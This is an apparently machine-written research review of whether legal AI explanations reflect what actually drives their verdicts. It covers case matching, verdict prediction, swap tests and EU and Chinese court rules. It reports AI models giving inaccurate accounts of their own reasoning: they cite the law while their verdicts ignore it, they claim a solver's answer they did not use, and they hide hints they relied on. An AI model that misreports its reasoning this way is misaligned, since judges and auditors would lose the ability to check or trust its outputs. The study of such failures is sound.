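|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | The highlights show two forgeries, and the label depends on them | No fault visible in this pair; test whether the model applies the right rule | The grounds are worth checking and arguing about |
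| Plausible but unfaithful | The highlights show two break-ins, but the label depends on the court's name | The highlights hide a fault; only changing the text will reveal it | The grounds may be sound, but they are no reason to trust the program |
| Implausible but faithful | The highlights show the court's name, and the label depends on it | The fault is in plain view and can guide retraining | A good reason to disregard the label |
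| Neither | The highlights show surnames, but the label depends on something else | Repair the explanation method before judging the model | No information about the label |

An implausible but faithful rationale just looks broken to a judge, but developers learn most from this kind because it exposes cues like "represented" that they can then train the model to ignore.

### Bad reasoning, or a bad account of it?

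MaRC's scores place its output in the row for implausible but faithful rationales. That would mean the classifier's reasoning is poor, but the classifier may have used sensible facts that the extraction method then split into unreadable fragments.

The second explanation has some merit. Neither MaRC nor ISR rewards complete sentences, and MaRC penalises length. The fragment that ends before "the children" comes from a sentence that any lawyer would consider relevant. In the trial with single passages, the guidelines also required experts to reject a passage if it left out necessary context that they couldn't reasonably infer.

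However, the sufficiency test gave the classifier the same broken text that the lawyer saw. With MaRC's fragments alone, the classifier kept about 61% of the confidence that the full text had added. If its prediction depended on who did what to whom, it should have lost far more of that confidence, since the lawyer couldn't follow the fragments. The classifier seems to need much less than a legal reason. The main objection is that MaRC searches for text that produces the right output, and such a search can find odd inputs that trigger a prediction but played little part in it when the classifier had the whole case.

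ISR's fragments from the Russian case also look less random on closer inspection. All 25 contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number. Santosh and colleagues noticed that their model focused on the beginnings of sentences, and suspected it was counting sentences to estimate the length of the text. Namazov and colleagues' classifier could be doing something similar, since their token counts suggest that non-violation cases are longer on average. Alternatively, the scoring methods may give high scores to punctuation. Deleting the paragraph numbers and running the classifier again would help settle this.

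Agreement with experts rose when Santosh and colleagues changed the training but kept the attribution method the same, which is the best evidence that the models are at least partly at fault. The highlights also went from scattered single words to longer stretches of text, so a rationale's fragmented look can come partly from the model. Bad reasoning probably explains much of the 2026 result, and the extraction methods make the reasoning look worse than it is.

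A direct test would be to extend every fragment to its full sentence and show the results to a lawyer again, alongside the same number of randomly chosen sentences. If the lawyer then found the rationales convincing, the problem was mostly the extraction method. IOT-Match already selects whole sentences, so a lawyer who rejected its rationales for a pair of cases would be objecting to the choice of sentences.

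## Do the reasons language models write explain their legal verdicts?

Language models can give their reasons in full sentences, which are easier for a lawyer to follow than fragments like MaRC's. Lawyers often rate this prose highly. But when researchers kept the facts of a case and changed the law in question, small and mid-sized models often gave the same verdict, even though their reasons nearly always named the right law. The studies cover single cases and contracts, so they are only indirect evidence about case matching.

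### What do lawyers' ratings measure?

Three projects on Indian court cases asked legal experts to score explanations written by language models. The models in Nair and Anish's project and in *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether an appeal succeeded. The models in *PROSLEX* predicted which of seven criminal statutes applied to the facts of a case.

| | Raters | Explanations | Scale | Average scores |
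|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and Anish | Three advocates with 7 to 8 years' experience | 25 for each of four models | 1–5 | 3.29–4.96 |
| *PROSLEX* | Legal experts, number not given | 49 for each of four models | 0–4 | 3.16–3.91 |
| Nigam and colleagues | Legal professionals, number not given in the main text | A "representative subset" from one model | 1–10 | 3.9–5.5 |

The highest score in the table, 4.96 out of 5, is for how well GPT-4o mini's explanations connected the facts to the *predicted* outcome. The advocates' 75 ratings fell three points short of the maximum in total. GPT-4o mini predicted only about four in five appeals correctly, so a typical sample of 25 would include about five wrong predictions. If this sample was typical, the advocates gave nearly full marks even to explanations of wrong predictions.

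The scale in *PROSLEX* works the same way. A 4 means the explanation fully supports the predicted statute, whether or not that statute applies. GPT-4 averaged 3.91, and 47 of its 49 explanations scored a 4. But even a correct prediction can be poorly supported. In one case GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but cited a scuffle at a hospital, which isn't enough to establish the offence. The experts marked a different passage, in which the appellant led a group that assaulted and threatened the staff.

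Some of the scores are also hard to understand. One of the seven statutes punishes making evidence of a crime disappear. A sentence about claimants who wanted 12% additional compensation got a 4 as a reason for applying this statute, while a sentence about someone handing over part of a severed head got a 0. The two scores may have been swapped in the paper's table.

In both appeal projects, the models' input usually included the court's ruling. Nair and Anish's program summarises the ruling before it "predicts" the outcome, so a good explanation is partly a good summary of the judge's reasons. Nigam and colleagues also tried giving their model, Llama-3.1-8B, only the facts. Its predictions on appeals with a single outcome were then right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. The average score experts gave its explanations fell much less, from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 10, so the model could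 still write a passable argument for an outcome it was more or less guessing.

The advocates agreed with each other fairly well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.63 to 0.70. The experts in Nigam and colleagues' study agreed less, at 0.28 to 0.51. Expert ratings are still better evidence of plausibility than word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, which were mostly highest for Qwen2.5-7B, a model the advocates rated well below GPT-4o mini. But ratings measure only plausibility, because an advocate who reads a case, a prediction and an explanation cannot tell whether the model would have predicted something else without the stated reason.

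### Changing the law but not the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this by changing the law in the question. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without his consent. A model should probably answer yes if asked whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, and no if asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. A model that says "violation" both times may be reacting to the bad treatment rather than to the article.

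One study tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks. Each model was prompted to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on and end with a verdict.

| Task | What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome classification: did the ECtHR find a violation of a given article? | The article | 31.0–65.5% |
| Topic classification: does a US Supreme Court opinion concern a given area of law? | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
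| Contracts: does a confidentiality agreement imply a given obligation? | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD: which of five statements of a cited case's holding fits a gap in a US judgment? | The cited case's name | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100% of their outputs. The prompt required this and the question usually contained the name, so these figures show little more than that the models could follow instructions. The researchers' main finding is the gap between these figures and the lower ones in the table.

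That gap is misleading, though, because keeping the same verdict can be correct. If the state violated neither article, "no violation" is the right answer to both questions. In the contracts, the correct answer changed for only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. The models changed theirs slightly more often, 43.3 to 50.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B, for instance, changed its verdict for 13 agreements, but the correct answer had changed for only eight of them.

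The researchers therefore also reported results for cases where the two correct answers differ, so a perfect model would always change its verdict. They drew new samples of these cases for the two courts. They measured how often a verdict changed when they reworded the question but kept the same article.

| | ECtHR, original sample | ECtHR, correct answers differ | ECtHR, question reworded | Supreme Court, correct answers differ |
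|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 48.1% | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.9% | 13.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.3% | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

On the restricted samples, no model scored close to 100%. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would change its verdict half the time, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the verdicts depended on the law.

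A model can also fail this test by applying the law badly. When the correct answers differ and the verdict stays the same, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the error may be an honest misreading of the article. Qwen3-8B was right about Article 8 in 88.9% of the original cases. If it were equally accurate about Article 3, and its errors on the two questions were unrelated, it would change its verdict in about 80% of the restricted cases:

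0.889² + 0.111² ≈ 0.80

It actually changed 48.1%. Some of the shortfall may come from a weaker grasp of Article 3, but much of it probably arose because the same facts led the model to the same verdict under both articles.

The rewording test shows that the models didn't ignore the law entirely. A new wording changed 13.8 to 23.3% of verdicts, and a new article changed more for every model when compared on the original samples. The researchers also tried a placeholder authority with no legal standing as a baseline, and for the two Qwen models it changed more ECtHR verdicts than the real article did. But the placeholder is a poor measure of random instability, because the sensible answer to whether a state violated a non-existent article is "no", so a model would be correct to reverse every verdict of "violation".

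These figures all come from samples of about 30 cases, so one case moves a score by more than three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Larger models didn't clearly do better. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 76.7% of its verdicts on Supreme Court opinions, more than any other model, but only 40.0% on ECtHR cases, which put it in the middle of the range.

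One difference between models did remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers used the models' internal states to estimate which verdict a model favoured at the end of each sentence, and from that, when it settled on a verdict. On the Supreme Court opinions, Qwen3-14B always named the area of law again after settling, but changed its verdict in only 30% of cases. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning that the researchers had to reconstruct from partial files, never named the area again and changed its verdict in 70%. How often a model mentions the law seems to be a poor guide to how much the law affects its verdict.

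The same method found no ECtHR case in which a model settled on a verdict before naming the article. But it could rarely have detected an earlier decision, because measurements began at the end of the model's first sentence, and models had usually restated the article by then.

### A precedent's name may be redundant

The CaseHOLD result is the weakest evidence of unfaithful reasons of the four, although it looks the worst because at most 21.7% of answers changed. The researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left everything else alone, including the five candidate holdings, so the correct answer stayed the same. A good lawyer who read the excerpt with the name covered would often choose the same holding, because the surrounding text describes the legal point.

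So the name may be redundant even if the model takes the precedent into account. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. One way to do so would be to replace the cited case with a real case that has a different holding and rewrite the surrounding text to fit. A model that still chose the old holding would be making a mistake.

### Legal reasons leave things out

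A written reason can also be inadequate because the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with legal entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a contract clause. They took examples from the same collection of confidentiality agreements and relabelled them under strict logic, where a statement follows from a clause only if it must be true whenever the clause is true.

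Many sound legal inferences failed this standard. One clause says that the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would readily conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't say. Going by the paper's table, 71 of the 210 statements that originally followed from their clauses became "neutral". (The text puts the number of relabelled examples at 400, but the table adds up to 500.)

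People trained in formal reasoning also found it hard to judge whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels (kappa = 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

A model's reasons can leave out assumptions that its verdict depends on, which is a problem for anyone who reads them as a proof. "Both men forged identity cards" doesn't logically imply that Ruan's and Zhou's cases partly match. That conclusion also requires assuming that a shared offence is enough for a partial match and that the border crossing isn't enough for a mismatch. Legal writing normally leaves such assumptions out, and spelling out all of them would make an explanation unreadable. But a lawyer who disputes the label may well be disputing one of them.

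Wang and colleagues next asked whether formal logic could make models' reasoning stricter. Five models translated each clause and statement into logical formulas. In one version, the model then gave the answer itself, supposedly by running a solver, which is a program that checks what follows from the formulas. In another, the researchers actually ran the solver.

| | Direct answer | Model's answer from the formulas | Solver's answer |
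|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |

The figures are the share of correct labels, and always answering with the most common label would score 48%. The researchers conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It clearly did for Claude, which gained 20 points, but Qwen and Llama gained only a little and the other two models did slightly worse.

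The better accuracy doesn't show that the formulas produced the answers. Models often labelled a statement as following from the clause, or contradicting it, when the solver found that it did neither. This mismatch, which the researchers call "scope laundering", occurred in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen. Qwen's rate was 28.6% when formulas that failed to run were excluded. Claude's own answers were right more often than the solver's, so it must have reached some of them by means other than the written formulas. A lawyer could therefore check every formula without checking what determined the answer.

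The solver's answer follows from the formulas, which makes it easier to audit. But it is only as accurate as the translation into formulas, and models sometimes added obligations that were not in the contract. Broken code also accounts for part of the solver's low accuracy. Even after three repair attempts, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were unusable.

Wang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for solvers. When a conclusion doesn't strictly follow, a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer could decide whether to accept them. The lawyer would then spend time on the part of the reasoning that is open to argument.

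### Can a model's explanation help to predict it?

Outside law, researchers disagree about how much to trust a model's account of its own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar profile, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

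(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 6 of the 20 percentage points between 80% and 100%, which is a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help an observer as much, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage was small but appeared in all five model families. It suggests that the explanations contain some information that an outsider couldn't infer from the answer.

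Depending on the model, about 6 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They consider a model's written reasoning a faithful explanation only if the steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the steps, and the text includes every important cause. They also expect the reasoning to be sound by the standards of the field. They cite experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. In their survey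 of 1,000 papers that used step-by-step reasoning, 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model worked, including three of the 13 papers on law and finance.

The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, and the papers share an author, Noah Siegel. Explanations can be useful on average and still leave out important causes. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be informative, especially on hard problems where a model needs intermediate steps to reach the answer, but they object to treating it as sufficient without further checks. For a judge with one pair of cases, that objection matters more than an average over 7,000 questions, because the judge can't tell whether this explanation is one of the misleading ones.

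It is also uncertain how far the positive result extends to law. Explanations helped most with diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%), and a legal verdict resembles both in some ways. The similar profiles differed in at most two features, while two judgments can differ in hundreds of ways.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate, even if they don't record how the model reached its answer. For example, a lawyer could check the facts cited in an explanation of a match and decide whether they justify the label. But the paper adds that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so it doesn't treat usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness.

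Most of the legal evidence comes from models far behind those of late 2026. Sadhu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and the most recent model in Wang and colleagues' study is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models at the start of 2026, but not on legal tasks. Much of the evidence in Barez and colleagues' paper concerns even older models.

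In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to explain why a request, such as an application for public housing, was denied under a fixed set of rules. When several rules applied, 92 to 99% of the five frontier models' explanations cited enough facts that changing those facts could reverse the denial. However, the models were given the rules and were explaining a decision they hadn't made, so this doesn't show how well they explain their own verdicts.

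### A swap test for Ruan and Zhou

Researchers could test explanations of a match the same way, by changing one thing and checking whether the verdict changes. Nobody has run this test on Ruan's and Zhou's cases, but they can illustrate it. Suppose a language model labels the two cases "partially matched" and explains that both men forged identity cards but only Ruan was involved in smuggling people across the border. If that explanation is faithful, the label should depend on whether the two men committed the same offence and on Ruan's involvement in smuggling.

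A researcher would prepare several versions of the pair and ask the model to label each one afresh:

| Change to the judgments | Expected label |
|---|---|
| None | Partial match |
| Zhou ran a gambling den instead of forging a card | Mismatch |
| Ruan ran a gambling den instead of forging a card | Mismatch |
| Both men ran gambling dens instead | Partial match |
| The sentences about forgery have new wording but the same meaning | Partial match |
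| Zhou used the forged card to rent a flat, not to find a job | Partial match |
| Ruan's border crossing and the argument about it are gone | Match |

The version with two gambling dens is particularly useful because a match is a relation between cases. A model that compares the offences would go back to "partial match", and its new explanation should mention gambling, whereas one that has only learned to associate identity cards with partial matches would call this version a mismatch.

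Judgments repeat facts, so each change has to cover every mention of the altered fact and the article of law. A lawyer should also label every version before seeing the model's answers, because the expected labels are only guesses. For example, the lawyer might consider the two confessions enough for a partial match even when the offences differ.

As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, language models can give different answers to the same question, and even a missing comma can change the result. The researcher should therefore run each version perhaps 20 times. Suppose the model answers "partial match" 18 times for the original pair, 17 times for the reworded one, 5 times when only Zhou's offence changes, and 16 times when both offences change. Those results would be good evidence that the label depended on the shared offence.

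A label that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Arunkumar describes a family who are ineligible for public housing for two reasons, because they have too much money and because they own a suitable home. An explanation that mentions only the money is true, but the family would still be ineligible if they spent it. Similarly, the model might have two sufficient reasons for calling Ruan's and Zhou's cases a partial match, the forgeries and the confessions.

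To check, the researcher could edit the case so that Zhou denies the charge, first alone and then with the change of offence. If the label changes only when both facts change, the forgery was a real reason and the explanation left out another one. If the label stays the same even when both facts change, it depends on something the explanation doesn't mention, such as similar wording elsewhere in the two judgments.

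Estimating how often a model's explanations pass would require testing many pairs. With 30 pairs, as in Sadhu and colleagues' samples, a pass rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction, and with 200 pairs by about seven. At six altered versions per pair, testing 200 pairs would require 1,200 altered versions. A language model could draft them, but a lawyer would still have to check and label each one.

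## Should an explanation report causes or give legal reasons?

A judge publishes reasons, and an appeal court considers whether they support the decision, usually without investigating how the judge actually reached it. Some scholars would hold a program's explanations to the same standard, which would make plausibility matter more than faithfulness. But legal systems have other ways of dealing with a judge's hidden motives, and most of them don't work on a program.

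### The hunch and the opinion

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described how he decided difficult cases. He studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch about which side should win. The orderly legal reasoning came later, in the written opinion.

If Hutcheson was typical, published reasons are a poor record of how judges decide. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued that this doesn't count against the reasons, because discovering an answer and justifying it are separate processes. He imagined a scientist who finds a vaccine by drawing a chemical formula from a hat. Trials can still show that the vaccine works. Similarly, a judge can reach a legally correct answer by a hunch, but has to show in the opinion that it is correct.

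Researchers can test whether judges' stated reasons are faithful by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the decision changes. Because judges can't forget a case they have already decided, researchers give different versions to different judges. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn did this with US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The judges decided an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, and the researchers varied a precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, had a large effect on the decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, so those reasons were unfaithful by the standards researchers apply to models.

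An appeal court would normally uphold such a decision if the stated reasons supported it in law. But it would overturn the decision if the judge had taken a bribe, however good the reasons were. Legal systems have never relied on published reasons alone. They also try to control causes like bribery, mostly in advance, for example by barring judges from cases in which they have a personal interest.

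### Material facts and factors

The jurist Arthur Goodhart's *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) is an influential account of what to look for in an earlier case. Goodhart found the principle of a case in the facts that the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. A case could be a precedent even if the judge's reasoning was faulty. Goodhart also presumed that details of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise. On this approach, Zhou's use of his forged card to find a job matters only if the court treated it as material.

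An explanation of a match should therefore identify the material facts that the cases share and those they don't. Two early programs, HYPO and CATO, also produced the arguments that lawyers build from such facts. Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s for disputes about trade secrets, and Vincent Aleven developed CATO in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases. Both programs describe a case by its *factors*, typical facts that favour one side, which people extract by hand. No factor settles the outcome by itself, and as Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain, a factor's strength depends on the context.

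Suppose a manufacturer sues a rival for stealing its glue recipe. There are two earlier cases, one about paint, which the manufacturer won, and one about varnish, which the rival won.

| Factor | Favours | Glue (undecided) | Paint (manufacturer won) | Varnish (rival won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival agreed not to disclose the recipe | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer took security measures | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No |
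| The rival bribed an employee | Manufacturer | No | Yes | No |
| The manufacturer revealed the recipe in negotiations | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemists could work out the recipe from the product | Rival | Yes | No | Yes |

An argument in the style of HYPO has three steps:

1. The glue manufacturer cites the paint case. Both manufacturers had a confidentiality agreement and took security measures, and the paint manufacturer won although it had revealed its recipe in negotiations.
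2. The rival distinguishes the paint case, which involved a bribe and a recipe that nobody could work out from the product. It then offers the varnish case as a counterexample, since that manufacturer had an agreement too and still lost.
3. The glue manufacturer distinguishes the varnish case, because the varnish manufacturer took no security measures.

Each earlier case shares three factors with the glue dispute. HYPO would rank one above the other only if its shared factors included all of the other's and more. Neither case meets that condition, so the program leaves the choice to a person. CATO can also play down a difference with a hierarchy that links factors to broader legal issues. For example, the rival could answer the third step by pointing out that a confidentiality agreement is itself an effort to keep a recipe secret.

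Highlighting the same facts in the judgments would give a reader much less information, because the highlights wouldn't show which side each fact helps. The pro and con labels in ELAM don't show this either, since they record only whether a rationale has a counterpart in the other case.

Highlights also leave out the rule that makes a fact matter. Under Article 348 of China's Criminal Law, possessing 50 grams or more of methamphetamine carries at least seven years in prison, while 10 to 50 grams normally carries at most three. So 12 and 45 grams fall in the same sentencing band, but 45 and 55 grams don't. A program could highlight the amounts in both pairs of cases, and a reader who didn't know the thresholds would probably think the first pair differed more.

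In HYPO, the legal reasons are also causes of the program's output. The program selects cases by their factors and builds its arguments from those same factors, so there is little room for the stated reasons to differ from the actual ones. But this applies only after someone has chosen the factors and decided which ones are present. HYPO can't build arguments from a kind of fact that its designers didn't foresee, and if a language model extracts the factors, the question of faithfulness arises again at that step.

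### The case for legal reasons

In *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito (2021) argues that a machine's decisions need explaining but its internal processes don't. People explain their decisions without describing their neurons or even their thoughts. They restate the decision in a way that answers the listener's question, and the listener can then ask another. She quotes the legal theorists Canale and Tuzet, who hold that a court's reasons are the legal grounds that justify its decision, not a psychological account of how it came about. Esposito concludes that a program's processes can remain incomprehensible if the program can give comprehensible legal reasons.

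A causal account may also be useless in a legal argument. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, makes this point about programs that can offer only a causal or statistical account of how they process data. If a matcher's explanation is that both courts convicted a defendant of forgery, the opposing lawyer can reply that only one of the defendants was also involved in smuggling people across a border. An explanation that certain words raised the score by 0.3 gives the lawyer no legal claim to dispute. Legal reasons are also easier to check, because anyone with the two judgments can do it without access to the model.

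On this view, an explanation should be judged by its plausibility, provided that the reader is free to object. Esposito doesn't go quite that far. She describes explanations as restating how the algorithm worked, and she wants them to give people some control over the machine. An explanation unrelated to the output would not give them that control.

Her second argument is that legal reasons need some ambiguity, because a lawyer contests a decision by offering another reasonable interpretation. She describes a program's argument as a series of formal steps, in which a lawyer can find an error but no interpretation to dispute. The danger, then, is that machines explain "too much, and too precisely".

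This fits programs that build formal arguments better than it fits current language models, which easily write vague prose. Esposito would probably reply that a language model still doesn't mean anything by its words, but the opposing lawyer can dispute a written interpretation regardless of who or what wrote it, as lawyers already do with statutes whose authors are dead.

### The case for causes

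Judges are expected to stand by their reasons. If a judge holds that a shared offence is enough for a partial match, lawyers will quote this in the next case, and the judge will have to follow it or explain why not. But a program whose explanations are detached from its labels can give the same reason for the next pair and the opposite label. In Wasserstrom's example, a trial shows that a vaccine formula drawn from a hat works. That is no reason to trust the next formula drawn. A court that adopts a matcher will use it for thousands of pairs, so it needs to know how the matcher produces its labels.

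Legal reasons that don't report what caused a match can also hide bias. Suppose a matcher tends to pair defendants from other provinces with earlier cases that ended in harsh sentences, and local defendants with cases that ended in lenient ones. A large database has plenty of similar cases with either outcome, so each explanation could cite real and relevant similarities, and no single explanation would look wrong. Human judges can be biased in the same way, but an appeal goes to different judges. If every court used the same program, its bias would be the same on appeal.

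Reading an explanation carefully gives little protection against being misled by it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite research in which people found the explanations of deceptive systems as convincing as those of truthful ones.

Their own study of outcome classification also tested whether a model used legal concepts. For one part, they used 735 ECtHR cases about the right to a fair trial, in which annotators had recorded concepts that serve as factors in a rule-based system. They altered the model's internal representation of each case so that a simple classifier could no longer detect a given concept, then checked the model's predictions. Across all the concepts tested, including types of legal argument from another dataset, F1 fell by at most 0.26 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

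The researchers conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. This is consistent with the evidence that models can reach the right answer on legally irrelevant grounds. But the test supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because the labels recorded only whether a concept came up in a case, not which side it favoured. Erasing the information that a case concerned delay might leave intact the information that the delay was the state's fault.

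### Reasons for the court, causes for the auditor

A natural compromise is to give people in court reasons they can check, and to give auditors, who examine the program as a whole, evidence about what causes its matches.

Suppose a judge has to sentence a man who possessed 55 grams of methamphetamine. A matcher returns an earlier case, in which a man with 45 grams got two years, and labels it a match. Its explanation is that both men possessed methamphetamine and confessed, and that Article 348 applies to both. All of this is true, but the earlier case is a bad guide to the sentence because the two amounts fall in different sentencing bands.

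The judge can find this mistake without knowing how the program works, and the explanation helps by naming the article that contains the thresholds. But the judge corrects only one match. An auditor can rerun the program with the amount changed to 45 or 500 grams and find that the label never changes. That would mean the program probably ignores amounts, which makes its other drug matches suspect too.

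The division of labour works here because anyone who knows the law can see the error. Now suppose the man had 40 grams and the program picks the harshest of several comparable cases because he comes from another province. The match and the stated reasons are legally sound, so the judge has nothing to correct. Only the auditor can detect the problem, by changing the province and checking whether the program picks a different case.

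The compromise is good, but the two groups still need information from each other. Judges need to know what the auditor tested and found, or they will keep trusting sound reasons given for a biased selection. Auditors need lawyers to tell them that the choice of cases for sentencing should change when the amount goes from 45 to 55 grams, but not when the province changes.

### What EU law requires

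The AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. This covers systems that courts use or that others use on their behalf, but would not normally include a private lawyer's research tool.

Whether a case matcher is high-risk depends on what it does. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a program as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, identifies relevant precedents for the judge and suggests how they apply, but not if it only searches by keyword or general area of law. A matcher that compares the facts of two cases and explains the match to a judge is much closer to the first kind. The Commission's interpretation is not final, because it published its guidelines as a draft in May 2026 (*Draft Commission guidelines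 on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026) and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) applies | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules apply to systems for courts | 2 December 2027 |
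| Deadline for systems that public authorities already had in use | 2 August 2030 |

The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation already formally applies. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a court could argue that the right does not yet cover its matcher.

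The right to an explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, belongs to people who face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

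The first part of Article 86 concerns causes, but only the program's role in the human decision. If a judge had simply followed a matcher's output, a court that described that output as background reading would be giving a false explanation. The second part is close to what judges already provide in their reasons. Neither part clearly requires the court to explain why the program labelled two cases a match, so a court could probably comply even if the matcher's highlights had never passed a faithfulness test.

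The postponed rules come a little closer to requiring faithful explanations. Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires that the people who oversee it be able to interpret the output correctly. They probably could not do so with an explanation that misdescribes what the output depended on. But neither article mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it.

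EU data protection law may require more. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, quotes Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought people should receive both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court held that people may ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An invented justification would not meet that standard. However, this right concerns automated decisions, which don't include a judge's independent conclusion after reading both cases.

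### What Chinese court policy requires

China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the University of Oxford. The main official text is the Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a judicial policy that applies nationwide. It bars AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results are only for reference, and judges may decline to use AI. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this position in his March 2026 work report, saying that AI in trials must remain an assistant and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

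The Opinions support programs that send judges similar cases and include a principle of transparency. The logic a system uses to assist a judge must be open to review by the responsible bodies in an explainable, testable and verifiable way. When a court starts using a system, the system's functions, performance and limits must be described in easily understood terms.

This comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Article 86, since a reviewer could hardly verify a system's logic from explanations unrelated to it. But the Opinions don't define these words, name a test or set a pass mark. They also don't give the parties a right to see the results of a review. The parties get the judge's reasons, including a response to any Guiding Case they cite.

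A matcher could also influence a judgment without appearing in those reasons. The Opinions support software that warns when a decision deviates from the usual pattern. If such software chose its comparison cases badly, a judge might change a sentence to avoid the warning and then justify the new sentence on sound legal grounds.
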